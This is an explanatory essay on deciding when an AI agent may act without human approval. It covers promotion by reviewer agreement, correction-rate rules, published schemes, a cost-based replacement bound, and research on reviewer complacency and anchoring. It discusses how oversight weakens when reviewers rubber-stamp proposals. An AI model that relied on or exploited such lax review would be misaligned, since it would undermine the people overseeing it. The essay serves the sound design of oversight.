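# Agreement with human reviewers as a test for giving an AI agent autonomy

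## How promotion by agreement works

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that produces text and also takes actions, such as issuing refunds, restarting servers, editing code or closing accounts. An organisation that uses an agent has to decide which of these actions need a person's approval first. Approving every action takes staff time that the agent should have saved, but without any review the organisation is exposed to the agent's mistakes. A common compromise is to begin with full human review and relax it as the agent builds up a record. An important part of that record is how often the agent's decisions matched its reviewers' decisions. Once they have matched closely enough for long enough, the agent may act without asking. This change is called a *promotion*, and a return to closer review is called a *demotion*.

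The general idea appears in international guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use data on an agent's demonstrated performance when deciding whether to relax approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

### From observing to acting alone

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. At first the agent only reads the requests and the staff's replies. Then it proposes a decision on each new request, while a member of staff still decides and pays. The retailer can show staff these proposals or hide them until the staff have decided, which engineers call shadow mode. In the next stage the agent acts with approval. It prepares the payment, and a person clicks a button to send it. Finally the agent pays refunds alone, and people check exceptions or a sample. At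 any of these stages, a *reviewer* is a person who either decides the case independently or approves, edits or rejects the agent's proposal.

Published schemes divide the path to autonomy at slightly different points. GitLab, which makes a platform for storing, testing and releasing code, describes three stages, in which the agent first suggests, then acts with approval, and finally runs autonomously within set limits. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and agents share, also has three stages. In shadow mode, nobody receives the agent's output. In trial mode, people may receive it, but a reviewer checks every result. In production mode, the operator's policy determines which results are checked. Such schemes are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale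 that Sheridan and Verplank created for the remote control of undersea machines.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by which of five roles they leave to the user. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for help with parts of it. A *collaborator* shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over any part. A *consultant* supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck, lacks a password or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The retailer's approval stage, in which a person clears every refund, is therefore stricter than the paper's approver level, where the agent already makes most of its decisions alone.

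Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent check in before each action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a narrow, simple task. Promotion by agreement is one way of making that choice. Feng and colleagues sketch another, in which testers first run the agent on benchmark tasks with no human help, then add help round by round until the agent passes a set accuracy.

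The choice need not cover everything an agent does. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a software team that lets its agent install routine updates to third-party code without approval. The agent also builds ordinary features, which a person reviews at the end, but a person must approve its plan before it changes the login system. Each such class of similar decisions is an *action category*. The retailer might set up separate categories for refunds under £50, larger refunds and account closures, then promote the agent in the first and keep it under full review in the other two.

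### Computing the rate

The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the agent and the reviewer make the same decision. The *approval rate* is the share of the agent's proposals that a reviewer accepts after seeing them. A *correction*, called an override in many schemes, is a reviewer's change to a proposal or rejection of it.

Suppose the retailer tries its agent on ten small refund requests. One employee decides each request without seeing the agent's proposal. A colleague with the same views on refunds sees the proposal and approves or corrects it.

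| Case | Request | Agent | Employee deciding alone | Colleague who sees the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mug arrived broken | Refund | Refund | Approves |
| 2 | Parcel one day late | Refund | Refuse | Rejects |
| 3 | Wrong size sent | Refund | Refund | Approves |
| 4 | Shoes worn for a month | Refuse | Refuse | Approves |
| 5 | Card charged twice | Refund | Refund | Approves |
| 6 | One item missing from box | Refund | Refund | Approves |
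| 7 | Lamp slightly scratched | Refund half | Refund in full | Approves |
| 8 | Change of mind after 60 days | Refuse | Refuse | Approves |
| 9 | Parcel never arrived | Refund | Refund | Approves |
| 10 | Charger does not work | Refund | Refund | Approves |

The agent and the first employee agree on eight cases, so the agreement rate is 80%. The colleague approves nine proposals, so the approval rate is 90% and the correction rate 10%. The lamp accounts for the gap. Half the price back is not what either of them would have chosen unprompted, but it is defensible, and the colleague lets it through. (Reviewers who have stopped reading closely can widen the same gap for a worse reason.)

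The retailer also needs a rule for what counts as a correction. If the colleague had kept the refund in case 10 but rewritten the message to the customer, a strict count would treat the rewrite as a correction and a lenient count would not. CHAP has an optional field where the reviewer can mark whether an override kept the agent's decision and improved the wording, or replaced the decision. Counting each kind of override helps show whether the agent's problem is its wording or its judgement, which need different fixes.

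To keep the figure current, an organisation can compute it over a *rolling window*, the most recent fixed number of cases. With a window of ten, case 11 replaces case 1. If the agent and the first employee agree on case 11, the agreement rate stays at 80%, because one agreement has replaced another. If they agree again on case 12, the rate rises to 90%, because case 2, the late parcel on which they disagreed, drops out. The *threshold* is the value that the rate must reach for promotion. With a threshold of 90%, the agent qualifies after case 12 but not after case 11, although it agreed with the employee on both. In a longer window, each case changes the rate less. With a window of 50, each case counts for two percentage points, so a threshold of "more than 95%" allows two disagreements, and a third lowers the rate to 94%.

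### The Digital Apprentice rule

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an exact promotion rule for an agent that learns one professional's working method. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill, set at one of four tiers. In the observing tier, it watches and produces nothing. In the sandbox tier, it writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them. In the draft tier, its outputs are intended for real use, and a person approves them before they have any outside effect. In the autonomous tier, it carries out the skill under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in for exceptions. To leave the observing tier, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. The promotion rule applies to every later move up.

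The rule divides the agent's outputs for a skill into successive windows of N outputs. For window number t, the correction rate is

ρ(t) = (outputs in window t that required a human correction) ÷ N

and the agent moves up a tier only if all of the following hold:

1. ρ(t) < ρ(t − 3). The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. ρ(t) ≤ τ. The correction rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling, τ.
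3. If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer of quality, a set proportion of the outputs in the window reach a set score. Without such a scorer this condition drops out.
4. A person explicitly authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The windows for promotion do not overlap; Weber and Taneja allow rolling windows only for monitoring an agent at work. In an invented example, each window holds 50 outputs and the ceiling is 5%. Reviewers correct 9 outputs in the first window and 6, 4 and 2 in the next three, giving rates of 18%, 12%, 8% and 4%. The fourth rate is below both the ceiling and the 18% rate from three windows earlier, so a manager may now sign. The agent could not have qualified sooner because the first comparison requires 200 outputs.

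Weber and Taneja chose a gap of three windows so that ordinary fluctuation would not pass for improvement. But if one applies the requirement for a fall literally, an agent with no corrections in any of the four windows fails, because zero is not lower than zero. An agent that has stayed at a steady 2% from the start also fails, while the agent that went from 18% to 4% passes. The condition suits an apprentice who learns on the job, but it adds little to the ceiling as a check on whether the present work is good enough, and it can exclude the better candidate.

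The count also records only whether an output needed a correction, so a clumsy greeting counts the same as a wrong decision. The rate depends on what reviewers notice, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge, so a low rate can come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who no longer checks carefully.

Their pilot did not test the promotion rule, because no agent in it earned a promotion and then worked without approval. Each arm used 40 to 60 prompts. One language model wrote the answers and another graded them on six qualities, such as grounding in approved sources and fit with the professional's style. In the first arm, the mean grade on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.717 for plain document retrieval and 0.957 for an agent that had gone through structured preparation. In the second arm, the requests moved to a new topic and the mean fell to 0.930, but a change of technique brought it back to 0.957.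 Humans had not yet validated these grades, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals.

### Promotion rules in use

GitLab's advice is less formal. It says that before a team widens an agent's autonomy in one step of a workflow, the team should track how often people accept the agent's output or how often its actions succeed, ask whether the people who rely on it are comfortable, and write down the rate that would justify the next stage. Once the step reaches that rate, the team should ask at regular reviews why it has not widened the agent's autonomy. GitLab offers acceptance and success as alternatives, but they can differ because a reviewer judges the output before the result is known. For example, a reviewer may accept a refund that turns out to have gone to a fraudster.

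Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, reports on a system in production. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, and his paper describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in the network of a large cloud provider. The agents have five trust levels, numbered from 0. At level 0 the agent suggests and an engineer acts; at level 1 the agent acts after an engineer's approval; at level 2 it acts and engineers review afterwards; at level 3 it handles approved categories of fault with no human involvement; at level 4 it may also refine its own procedures. Promotion depends on five measures:

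- the share of incidents that the agent resolved correctly without human intervention
- the average time to a verified resolution
- the share of its actions that were unnecessary or incorrect
- how often the system automatically undid its actions
- how often humans overrode its decisions

An agent has to do well enough on all of them, for a minimum period, before it moves up.

Malik reports that, for well-understood kinds of failure, the system resolves more than 90% of incidents without human intervention, and does so in minutes where engineers took hours. It acts needlessly in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which had an effect that customers could see. These are the operator's own figures, and the paper gives no counts behind them. They are also weak evidence for human agreement as a test, since the override rate is only one of the five measures. Malik's system checks a device's health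 after each repair, so it soon has evidence from the network of whether the repair worked, which most refund decisions don't provide. Malik also doesn't compare agents' override rates before promotion with their failure rates afterward, so the paper doesn't show whether one predicts the other.

Some schemes set numerical thresholds for promotion. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, names its levels after human jobs. A "junior" agent, which needs approval for every action, can become a "senior" agent, which acts and then notifies people, after four weeks in which reviewers accepted more than 95% of its recommendations. It also needs a clean incident record, security tests and several signatures. The framework's table of promotion criteria lists the 95% requirement under "accuracy". The acceptance rate measures accuracy only if reviewers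 accept every correct recommendation and reject every incorrect one, and the framework has no separate check that they do.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives human judgement a smaller role in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. An agent receives a score from 0 to 100, a weighted mix of accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency over its last 50 actions. The rate at which operators reject its proposals caps its safety score, so with 30% rejections, safety cannot exceed 70. Safety makes up a fifth of the total, and the top tier requires a score of 96. If the capped figure counts toward the total, as the description suggests, operators could reject nearly one proposal in five and the agent could still reach 96, provided it had perfect marks on everything else. A separate minimum for safety, whose value AWS does not give, could still keep the agent out of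 the top tier.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, instead requires at least three, five or eight working cycles, depending on the tier, with an error rate under the tier's limit and no critical errors.

| Scheme | What it measures | Bar for promotion | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Correction rate, optional quality score | Below the rate three windows earlier and below a ceiling of unstated value | Four windows of unstated length |
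| GitLab | Acceptance or success rate | Left to the team | "Enough instances" |
| Malik | Five measures, including override rate | Unstated | A minimum period of unstated length |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Acceptance rate | More than 95% | Four weeks, whatever the number of cases |
| AWS | Composite score, with rejections as a cap on safety | Five points above the bottom of the next tier | 50 actions |
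| *HAIF* | Error rate | Below the tier's limit | Three, five or eight cycles |
| CHAP | Agreement rate, override rate and others | Left to the operator | Left to the operator |

*CHAP* leaves thresholds open for good reason, since the right value depends on the domain, and a bank and a help desk should probably not share one. But an organisation that adopts one of these schemes often has to choose the numbers that determine how strict it is. When a scheme measures evidence by length of time, an agent that made ten recommendations in four weeks faces the same bar as one that made ten thousand, even though ten recommendations provide much less evidence.

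### What "valid" means for such a test

A test is valid for a purpose when its result is good evidence about what one wants to know. The retailer wants to know whether the agent's refund decisions will be acceptable once nobody checks them first. Decisions are acceptable if they are right often enough, by the best available determination of what was right, and the retailer can tolerate the errors. An agreement rate that is useless as a ground for promotion can still serve other purposes, such as showing the retailer where its refund policy confuses people.

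The test's validity depends on how much more often fit agents pass than unfit ones, not on a high threshold alone. Suppose 100 agents take the test, and 50 of them are fit, meaning they would act acceptably alone. If 45 of the fit agents and 40 of the unfit ones reach the threshold, 85 agents pass and 45 of those are fit. A pass then raises the chance that an agent is fit from 50% to 53%, which hardly justifies the reviewers' time. If only 5 of the unfit agents pass, a pass raises that chance to 90%. The agreement threshold could be 95% in both cases, and an agent that passed could have the same record in both.

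## The argument for promotion by agreement

An organisation that promotes an agent for matching its reviewers treats their decisions as the standard of a good decision. There is a serious case for doing this, even though reviewers make mistakes. It rests on the authority reviewers already hold, the kind of question they answer, how soon their answers arrive and how poor the usual alternatives are.

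### Why reviewers can serve as the standard

The retailer already lets its employee decide refunds. It chose her, trained her, gave her a spending limit and accepts the cost of her mistakes. If the agent decides as she does, promoting it gives it a power the retailer has already delegated once, with about the same results. The retailer only needs grounds to expect that refunds will go on much as before, and comparing the agent's decisions with hers provides direct evidence of that. It doesn't need to work out what an ideal refund decision would be.

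Some decisions also have no right answer apart from what the organisation wants. Whether a customer gets a half or full refund for a scratched lamp depends on how generous the retailer chooses to be. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), a paper on how people label text for language software, separates descriptive labelling, where each person gives an opinion, from prescriptive labelling, where everyone applies one view set out in guidelines. Refund decisions are prescriptive, because the retailer wants staff to apply its policy. The staff who apply it every day know best what it means in awkward cases. Weber and Taneja, whose agent learns from one professional, add that experts cannot fully put what they know into words. If so, no written answer key could replace the professional's own reaction to a draft.

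People who share a policy still disagree about cases, so a sensible bar for an agent is how well people agree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, used this idea to build a statistical test for researchers who want a language model to replace human labellers. They assume that nobody has an authoritative set of answers, so they compare the model with at least three human labellers instead. The test leaves out each labeller in turn. It counts the items on which the model matches the remaining people at least as well as the absent labeller does, and the items on which the labeller matches them at least as well as the model does. The model wins the comparison if its advantage is statistically significant after an allowance in its favour for being cheaper. If it wins at least half of the comparisons, Calderon and colleagues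 consider the replacement justified. They recommend using 50 to 100 items. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six models passed.

That test needs the same people to label every item, which few review queues could manage. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops this requirement. It collects several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that agreement is not meaningfully lower than when all the labels are human. About 100 items are often enough, though a retailer with one reviewer per case would have to send some cases to several people. By this reasoning, 85% agreement could be a good result for the refund agent if two employees agree on only 85% of requests. But both tests evaluate labels, and a wrong label does not directly pay out money or close an account, as a wrong action by an agent can.

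Agreement can also be measured quickly. The retailer may wait months to learn that a refund went to a fraudster, and it may never learn that a customer it refused was honest. The employee's decision is available the same day, from work she was already doing. In Weber and Taneja's design, the system also stores each correction and retrieves it for later requests, so the record used to support a promotion can also improve the agent within hours.

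The usual alternatives, benchmarks and managers' hunches, are worse. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that yields a score. Feng and colleagues object that benchmarks mostly measure capability, and that autonomy needs its own evaluation. Public benchmarks also use tasks written by others, while the retailer's agent has to deal with the retailer's own products, customers and rules. A written threshold improves on a manager's hunch because the decision rests, in GitLab's words, "on a number rather than a feeling". Colleagues can check a number and use it to show that a manager overrated the agent.

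Many teams relax review because the queue has grown too long. This is a poor reason, since a backlog shows how busy the reviewers are and gives no information about the agent. But the pressure is real. GitLab describes a company where agents submitted code changes faster than people could review them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a press report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week, with human review still in place. Jarmak adds that the figure doesn't show how thoroughly anyone reviews them. A team in that position will probably cut review somewhere, and an agreement record at least gives it a basis for choosing where.

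A private test set is a stronger alternative. *Soei* (2026), a proposed scheme for tracking the evidence behind coding agents' claims, grants autonomy in a class of tasks when the agent's results on a curated "golden" set meet a threshold. The operator can rerun the set after every model upgrade, and the scheme withdraws autonomy automatically if results fall too far. Agreement with a busy reviewer provides no comparable fixed standard. But someone has to write the correct answers, often the same experts who review the live work, and the set goes out of date as the work changes. An organisation with the resources to maintain a test set should probably keep one alongside the agreement record.

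### The replacement bound

A short calculation puts a ceiling on what an organisation can lose when it replaces a reviewer with an agent that nearly always agrees. Let A be the share of cases in which the two make the same decision, and C the largest cost that one wrong decision can have. Where they agree, the decision is the same, so replacing the reviewer changes nothing. Where they disagree, the worst possibility is that the reviewer's decision would have cost nothing and the agent's costs C. Disagreements make up 1 − A of cases, so

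expected loss per decision (agent) − expected loss per decision (reviewer) ≤ (1 − A) × C

This is the *replacement bound*. Suppose the retailer tries agents on two more jobs. One agent sorts incoming mail into folders by the office's own conventions, and the worst misfiling costs £20 in staff time and apologies. The other closes customer accounts over suspected abuse of the returns policy, and the worst wrongful closure loses a trade customer worth £5,000.

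| Job | Agreement | Largest cost of one error | Most that loss can rise per decision | Most over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting mail | 98% | £20 | £0.40 | £400 |
| Closing accounts | 98% | £5,000 | £100 | £100,000 |

The bound can also be used to choose the threshold. If the retailer will tolerate a rise of at most £1 per decision, it needs an agreement rate of at least 1 − 1/C, which is 95% for the mail and 99.98% for the accounts. Published schemes rarely derive their thresholds from costs. Jarmak traces one version of the familiar 95% to a practitioner's article that gives no measurements to support it. By the bound, 95% is enough when the worst error costs at most twenty times the rise the organisation will tolerate. An organisation that uses 95% for every action category is assuming, probably without noticing, that this condition holds in all of them.

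The true rise is usually well below the ceiling, because when the agent and the reviewer disagree, the reviewer is sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent and staff disagree on 20 letters in 1,000, and each error costs £20. If the agent is wrong on 12 of those letters and the staff on the other 8, the agent's errors cost £240 and the staff's would have cost £160. The loss rises by £80, or 8p per letter, compared with the ceiling of 40p.

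All this assumes that A is the true rate for the cases the agent will meet after promotion. Any observed rate is only an estimate of A. The argument also assumes that a decision costs the same whether the employee or the agent makes it. If both decide to refund £30 and the agent then pays the refund twice, they have agreed, but the agent's decision costs £30 more.

The cases must be separate too, so that one decision doesn't change which cases come next. This assumption is reasonable for refunds but doubtful for an agent that repairs servers. One unusual step can bring such an agent to a state that no engineer would have reached, where a record of agreement in ordinary states is little help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), a theoretical paper on programs that learn by copying a demonstrator, addresses this problem with an imitator that asks the demonstrator for guidance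 when it is unsure. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability under the imitator also has an upper limit, and that the requests for guidance quickly become rare. The proof doesn't cover an agent that loses the option of asking when it gains autonomy.

Above all, the bound is relative to the reviewer. If one counts errors without weighing their cost, the same reasoning gives

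agent's error rate ≤ reviewer's error rate + (1 − A)

Machine-learning researchers have long used this inequality. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022), for example, uses it to study how well software that analyses the structure of texts works on unfamiliar material. If the staff are wrong in 5% of cases and the agent agrees with them in 98%, the agent is wrong in at most 7%. If the staff are wrong in 30%, then at the same rate of agreement the agent is wrong in between 28% and 32%.

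*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses disagreement in much the same way to certify large neural networks. The researchers train a simpler model whose error rate they can bound, then measure how often the large network disagrees with it on fresh data. When each error counts equally, nobody has to supply the right answers for those data, and agreement appeals to the retailer for the same reason. But the researchers have a mathematical guarantee for the simpler model, while the retailer seldom has even an estimate of how often its staff are wrong.

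If A is an approval rate, the baseline becomes the existing process, in which the agent proposes and a person sometimes corrects it. Removing that person changes only the decisions they would have corrected, so the bound still holds. It holds even for a reviewer who approves everything unread, because removing someone who corrects nothing changes no decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes an agent whose approvals are a formality as already operating at a higher level of autonomy than the policy states. A very high approval rate may therefore be good evidence that review makes little difference but poor evidence that the decisions are acceptable.

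### The five premises

An organisation needs five premises to conclude from a high agreement rate that an agent's decisions will be acceptable once nobody checks them.

1. Reviewers judged for themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant agents permission, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.
2. Reviewers were mostly right, since an agent that matches bad decisions will repeat them.
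3. The average reflects what errors cost, although an agreement rate gives a £5 mistake and a £5,000 mistake the same weight.
4. The sample fixes the rate closely enough. Nine agreements in ten and ninety in a hundred both give 90%, as Jarmak notes, but the first figure is much less precise.
5. Behaviour under review carries over, so that the agent, the cases and the people who send them in stay much the same after promotion.

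An organisation that only wants to do no worse than its present process needs fewer of these conditions. It can set aside whether its reviewers judged for themselves and whether they were right, because the bound compares the agent with that process, good or bad. It can also ignore how costs vary if even the worst-case figure is tolerable, as 40p per letter probably is. But it always needs to know the rate, and the rate must hold after promotion.

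Mail sorting meets all five fairly easily. Filing a letter takes seconds, so staff can file a few hundred before they see where the agent would have put them. The right folder is the one where the office would look, so a consensus among staff nearly settles which folder is right. Most misfilings waste about the same few minutes, and the post provides plenty of examples. After promotion people still open the folders, so they will notice many of the misplaced letters and move them. The exception is a solicitor's letter with a deadline. Misfiling one can cost far more than £20, for reasons unrelated to house style. The retailer should take such letters out of the category before it relies on the bound.

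Every premise of the argument is weaker for account closure. The employee's view is independent only if she sets aside the agent's summary of suspicious returns and reads the order history herself. The retailer's policy defines abuse, but whether a customer committed it is a question of fact, and a misleading order history can fool both the agent and the employee. A wrongful closure may cost £5,000, while leaving an abuser's account open for another week may cost the retailer only one more bad return. If the retailer closes 30 accounts a month, it needs more than six weeks to collect 50 cases, and a single disagreement among them lowers the agreement rate to 98%. Once no employee reads the files, abusers may change their tactics. A customer who loses an account unfairly may also leave without complaining, and then the retailer never learns of the mistake.

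So 98% agreement can justify promotion in the mailroom but fall well short for account closures. For this reason, Jarmak would keep the two records separate. In her example, hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords and keys that other systems depend on. She would also require human approval permanently for some irreversible actions, whatever the agent's record. An organisation can sometimes avoid this by changing the action instead of waiting for a better agent. If the retailer's agent could only suspend an account for two days while the customer replied, the worst error might cost £50. At 98% agreement, the ceiling would then fall from £100 per decision to £1.

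### Capability and permission

For some organisations, whether an agent may act alone depends instead on who can be held accountable for the consequences, however well the agent performs. In the same way, a junior employee may be able to negotiate a contract but still need a director's signature.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a version they developed at ExxonMobil. They rate each agent twice on a five-point scale, once for what it can technically do (its capability level) and once for what the company authorises it to do (its allowed autonomy level). The capability level sets only an upper limit on autonomy, and within that limit the company should allow no more than it is prepared to be accountable for.

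Zheng and colleagues apply this to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of level 4, at which people set goals without supervising each step. The company keeps it at level 3, where a person approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depend on the same source. The other helps engineers who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of acting under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, because mistakes with oil-field equipment can endanger people and are often impossible to undo.

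*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from permission to carry it out independently. At one of its levels, for instance, the agent may draft proposals within a value limit but may not put any of them into effect. The retailer could keep its closure agent at that level indefinitely.

On this view, the appeal to the authority that reviewers already hold is incomplete. When the retailer gave its employee power over refunds, it could also ask her to explain a decision, retrain her or dismiss her. An agent can match all her decisions without becoming answerable in any of these ways. Someone else has to take responsibility, and even 100% agreement doesn't settle who. Jarmak argues that it should be someone with the authority, information, tools and time to intervene. The employee whose decisions the agent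 copied may have none of these once she stops seeing the cases.

But a manager who agrees to answer for an agent still needs to know how often it goes wrong and how badly, or she can't tell how much risk she is accepting. In the procedure that Zheng and colleagues describe, assessors decide whether the risk is acceptable, which they can hardly do without some idea of how the agent performs. Their two cases support this. The company allows the sensor-data agent more freedom partly because it can check the results against independent records. It has no such check on the advice about oil-field equipment, and Zheng and colleagues expect parts of that system to gain autonomy as automatic verification improves. They give no figures on errors or harm at the different levels of autonomy, so the cases illustrate the company's reasoning but don't show that it chose the right levels.

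Evidence for promotion can also come from the results of work that a team has already let the agent do alone. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* describes a software team that revisits its choices some months later. By then, routine updates to third-party code have run for a quarter without incident, but two changes to the login system have raised serious questions. Before a first promotion, a team has no such record and must rely more on the agreement rate.

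Whether someone will take responsibility for the agent's work can therefore be a separate question from how well it performs. The retailer might decide that nobody will answer for closures made without human approval, in which case the agent should not handle them alone, however high its agreement rate. A manager may be willing to answer for mail and small refunds, but she still needs evidence that the agent is ready. Weber and Taneja require both a low correction rate and a person's authorisation, which is the right combination as long as the person is free to refuse and the rate is a fair guide to what the agent will do.

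## What an approval shows about the reviewer's judgement

A customer asks for £40 back on a scratched lamp, and the agent proposes £20. The retailer's dashboard records that an employee agreed with the agent. She may have decided on £20 before she saw the proposal, or she may have read the proposal and clicked "approve". She may also have changed the £20 to £40 and then clicked "approve" because that button sends the money. Her decision is independent of the agent only if she made it before seeing the proposal, and a single agreement figure doesn't show how many decisions were made that way.

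Most published promotion schemes count approvals or corrections, which usually come from reviewers who have already seen the agent's answer. An organisation has to know how much judgement went into each approval or correction before it can use the record as evidence that the agent decides well.

### Approvals that hide an edit

Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query that an agent writes, but only after correcting it. The query might cover the wrong dates, read the wrong customer's data or run on the live system instead of a test copy. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the error every time if it worked alone. Jarmak therefore keeps two more rates beside the approval rate:

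- unmodified approval rate = proposals approved without a human change ÷ reviewed proposals
- modification rate = proposals changed by a human ÷ reviewed proposals

Suppose an agent writes 200 queries. Reviewers approve 120 as written, approve 70 after editing them and reject 10. The approval rate is 95%, the modification rate is 35% and the unmodified approval rate is 60%. A rule that requires 95% approval would promote this agent, although reviewers edited or rejected 40% of its queries.

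The simplest fix is a strict count, which treats every edit as a disagreement. This is the right default for an agent that will soon act without an editor. A lenient count requires someone to separate cosmetic edits from substantive ones, and a manager who wants to give the agent more autonomy may be inclined to call many of them cosmetic. Jarmak's safeguard is to fix the categories, and the procedure for checking that different people sort edits the same way, before anyone looks at the agreement rates.

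Proposals that nobody answers can distort the approval rate. If reviewers approve 76 proposals, reject 4 and let 20 expire, they have approved 95% of those they answered but 76% of all the agent's proposals. Jarmak warns that leaving out rejected and timed-out proposals makes an agent look more acceptable than it is. The 20 may have expired because the office was short of staff, so reporting them separately is fairer than treating them as rejections.

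### Inattention and anchoring

Even an unedited approval can overstate agreement. A reviewer may approve a proposal that she would have rejected if she had read it properly. If she does read it properly, the proposal may still change her idea of the right answer.

Researchers studied inattentive approval long before language models, especially in aviation. They call it *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less closely than one should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. An employee who clears refunds between phone calls is in that position. A long queue makes the problem worse, because time spent on one refund delays the rest.

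The other effect is *anchoring*, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own answer towards it. Where answers are numbers, researchers often measure the pull as

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

A weight of 0 means the employee ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If she first thought the lamp deserved £40, saw the agent's figure of £20 and settled on £30, the weight is 0.5. The gap between her figure and the agent's has halved, from £20 to £10. If the retailer treats amounts within £10 of each other as a match, her answer now counts as agreement when her first figure would not have, even though she was paying attention throughout.

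Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how an AI system's estimates affected the judgement of 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimate in view. In their final answers, they gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one, and more under time pressure. In about 7% of cases, an expert gave up an accurate estimate for an inaccurate one from the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

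The experts' accuracy still improved overall with the AI's help, although some of the gain could have come from practice, since everyone worked alone first. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about one half is generally reasonable for independent, well-meant advice, so anchoring is not always bad for the decision. A retailer may be happy for staff to give weight to a competent agent's view, but the more weight they give it, the less their agreement shows about whether the agent was right.

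### How far a visible proposal moves people

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) compared people who labelled text unaided with people who first saw a language model's suggestions. They hired 410 people online for a series of these comparisons. The main one used 200 excerpts from recorded conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, with 20 possible labels for themes such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Five people in each group labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

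| | Worked unaided | Saw GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The ranges cover three ways of displaying the suggestions, one of which told people that they came from AI. Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against the labels that people chose, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds those labels and falls when it adds others. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided group and 0.79 against a group that had seen the model's suggestions as plain text. An organisation with a threshold of 0.7 would have failed or passed the same work depending on whether its reviewers had seen the suggestions first.

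Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this shift towards the model's suggestions. The researchers mixed in test questions on which nearly everyone had agreed beforehand, and people who saw suggestions did not fail significantly more of them than people who didn't. Those who saw suggestions also spent longer on each excerpt, though some of that time may have gone to an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

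Some of that movement may have been an improvement. With 20 labels to consider, people working alone may have overlooked a few that the suggestions brought to mind, but the task has no answer key to show how often this happened. The participants were also not experts, and the themes were open to interpretation. A retailer would probably see a smaller effect where the answer is plain, such as when a customer's card was charged twice.

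Experience gives reviewers some protection against being misled by an AI's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures don't predict how often radiologists err with a real product. But given these results, it is risky to assume that a reviewer's approval is independent of the AI's suggestion just because she is senior.

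But people don't always defer to machines. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, so a low approval rate doesn't prove good judgement either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were better at overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, varies with the job, so an organisation can only find out how far its own approval rate overstates agreement by measuring it.

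### What Anthropic's approval rates show

The best-known production figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. But when the agent presented a plan for a piece of work, users rejected it 39% of the time.

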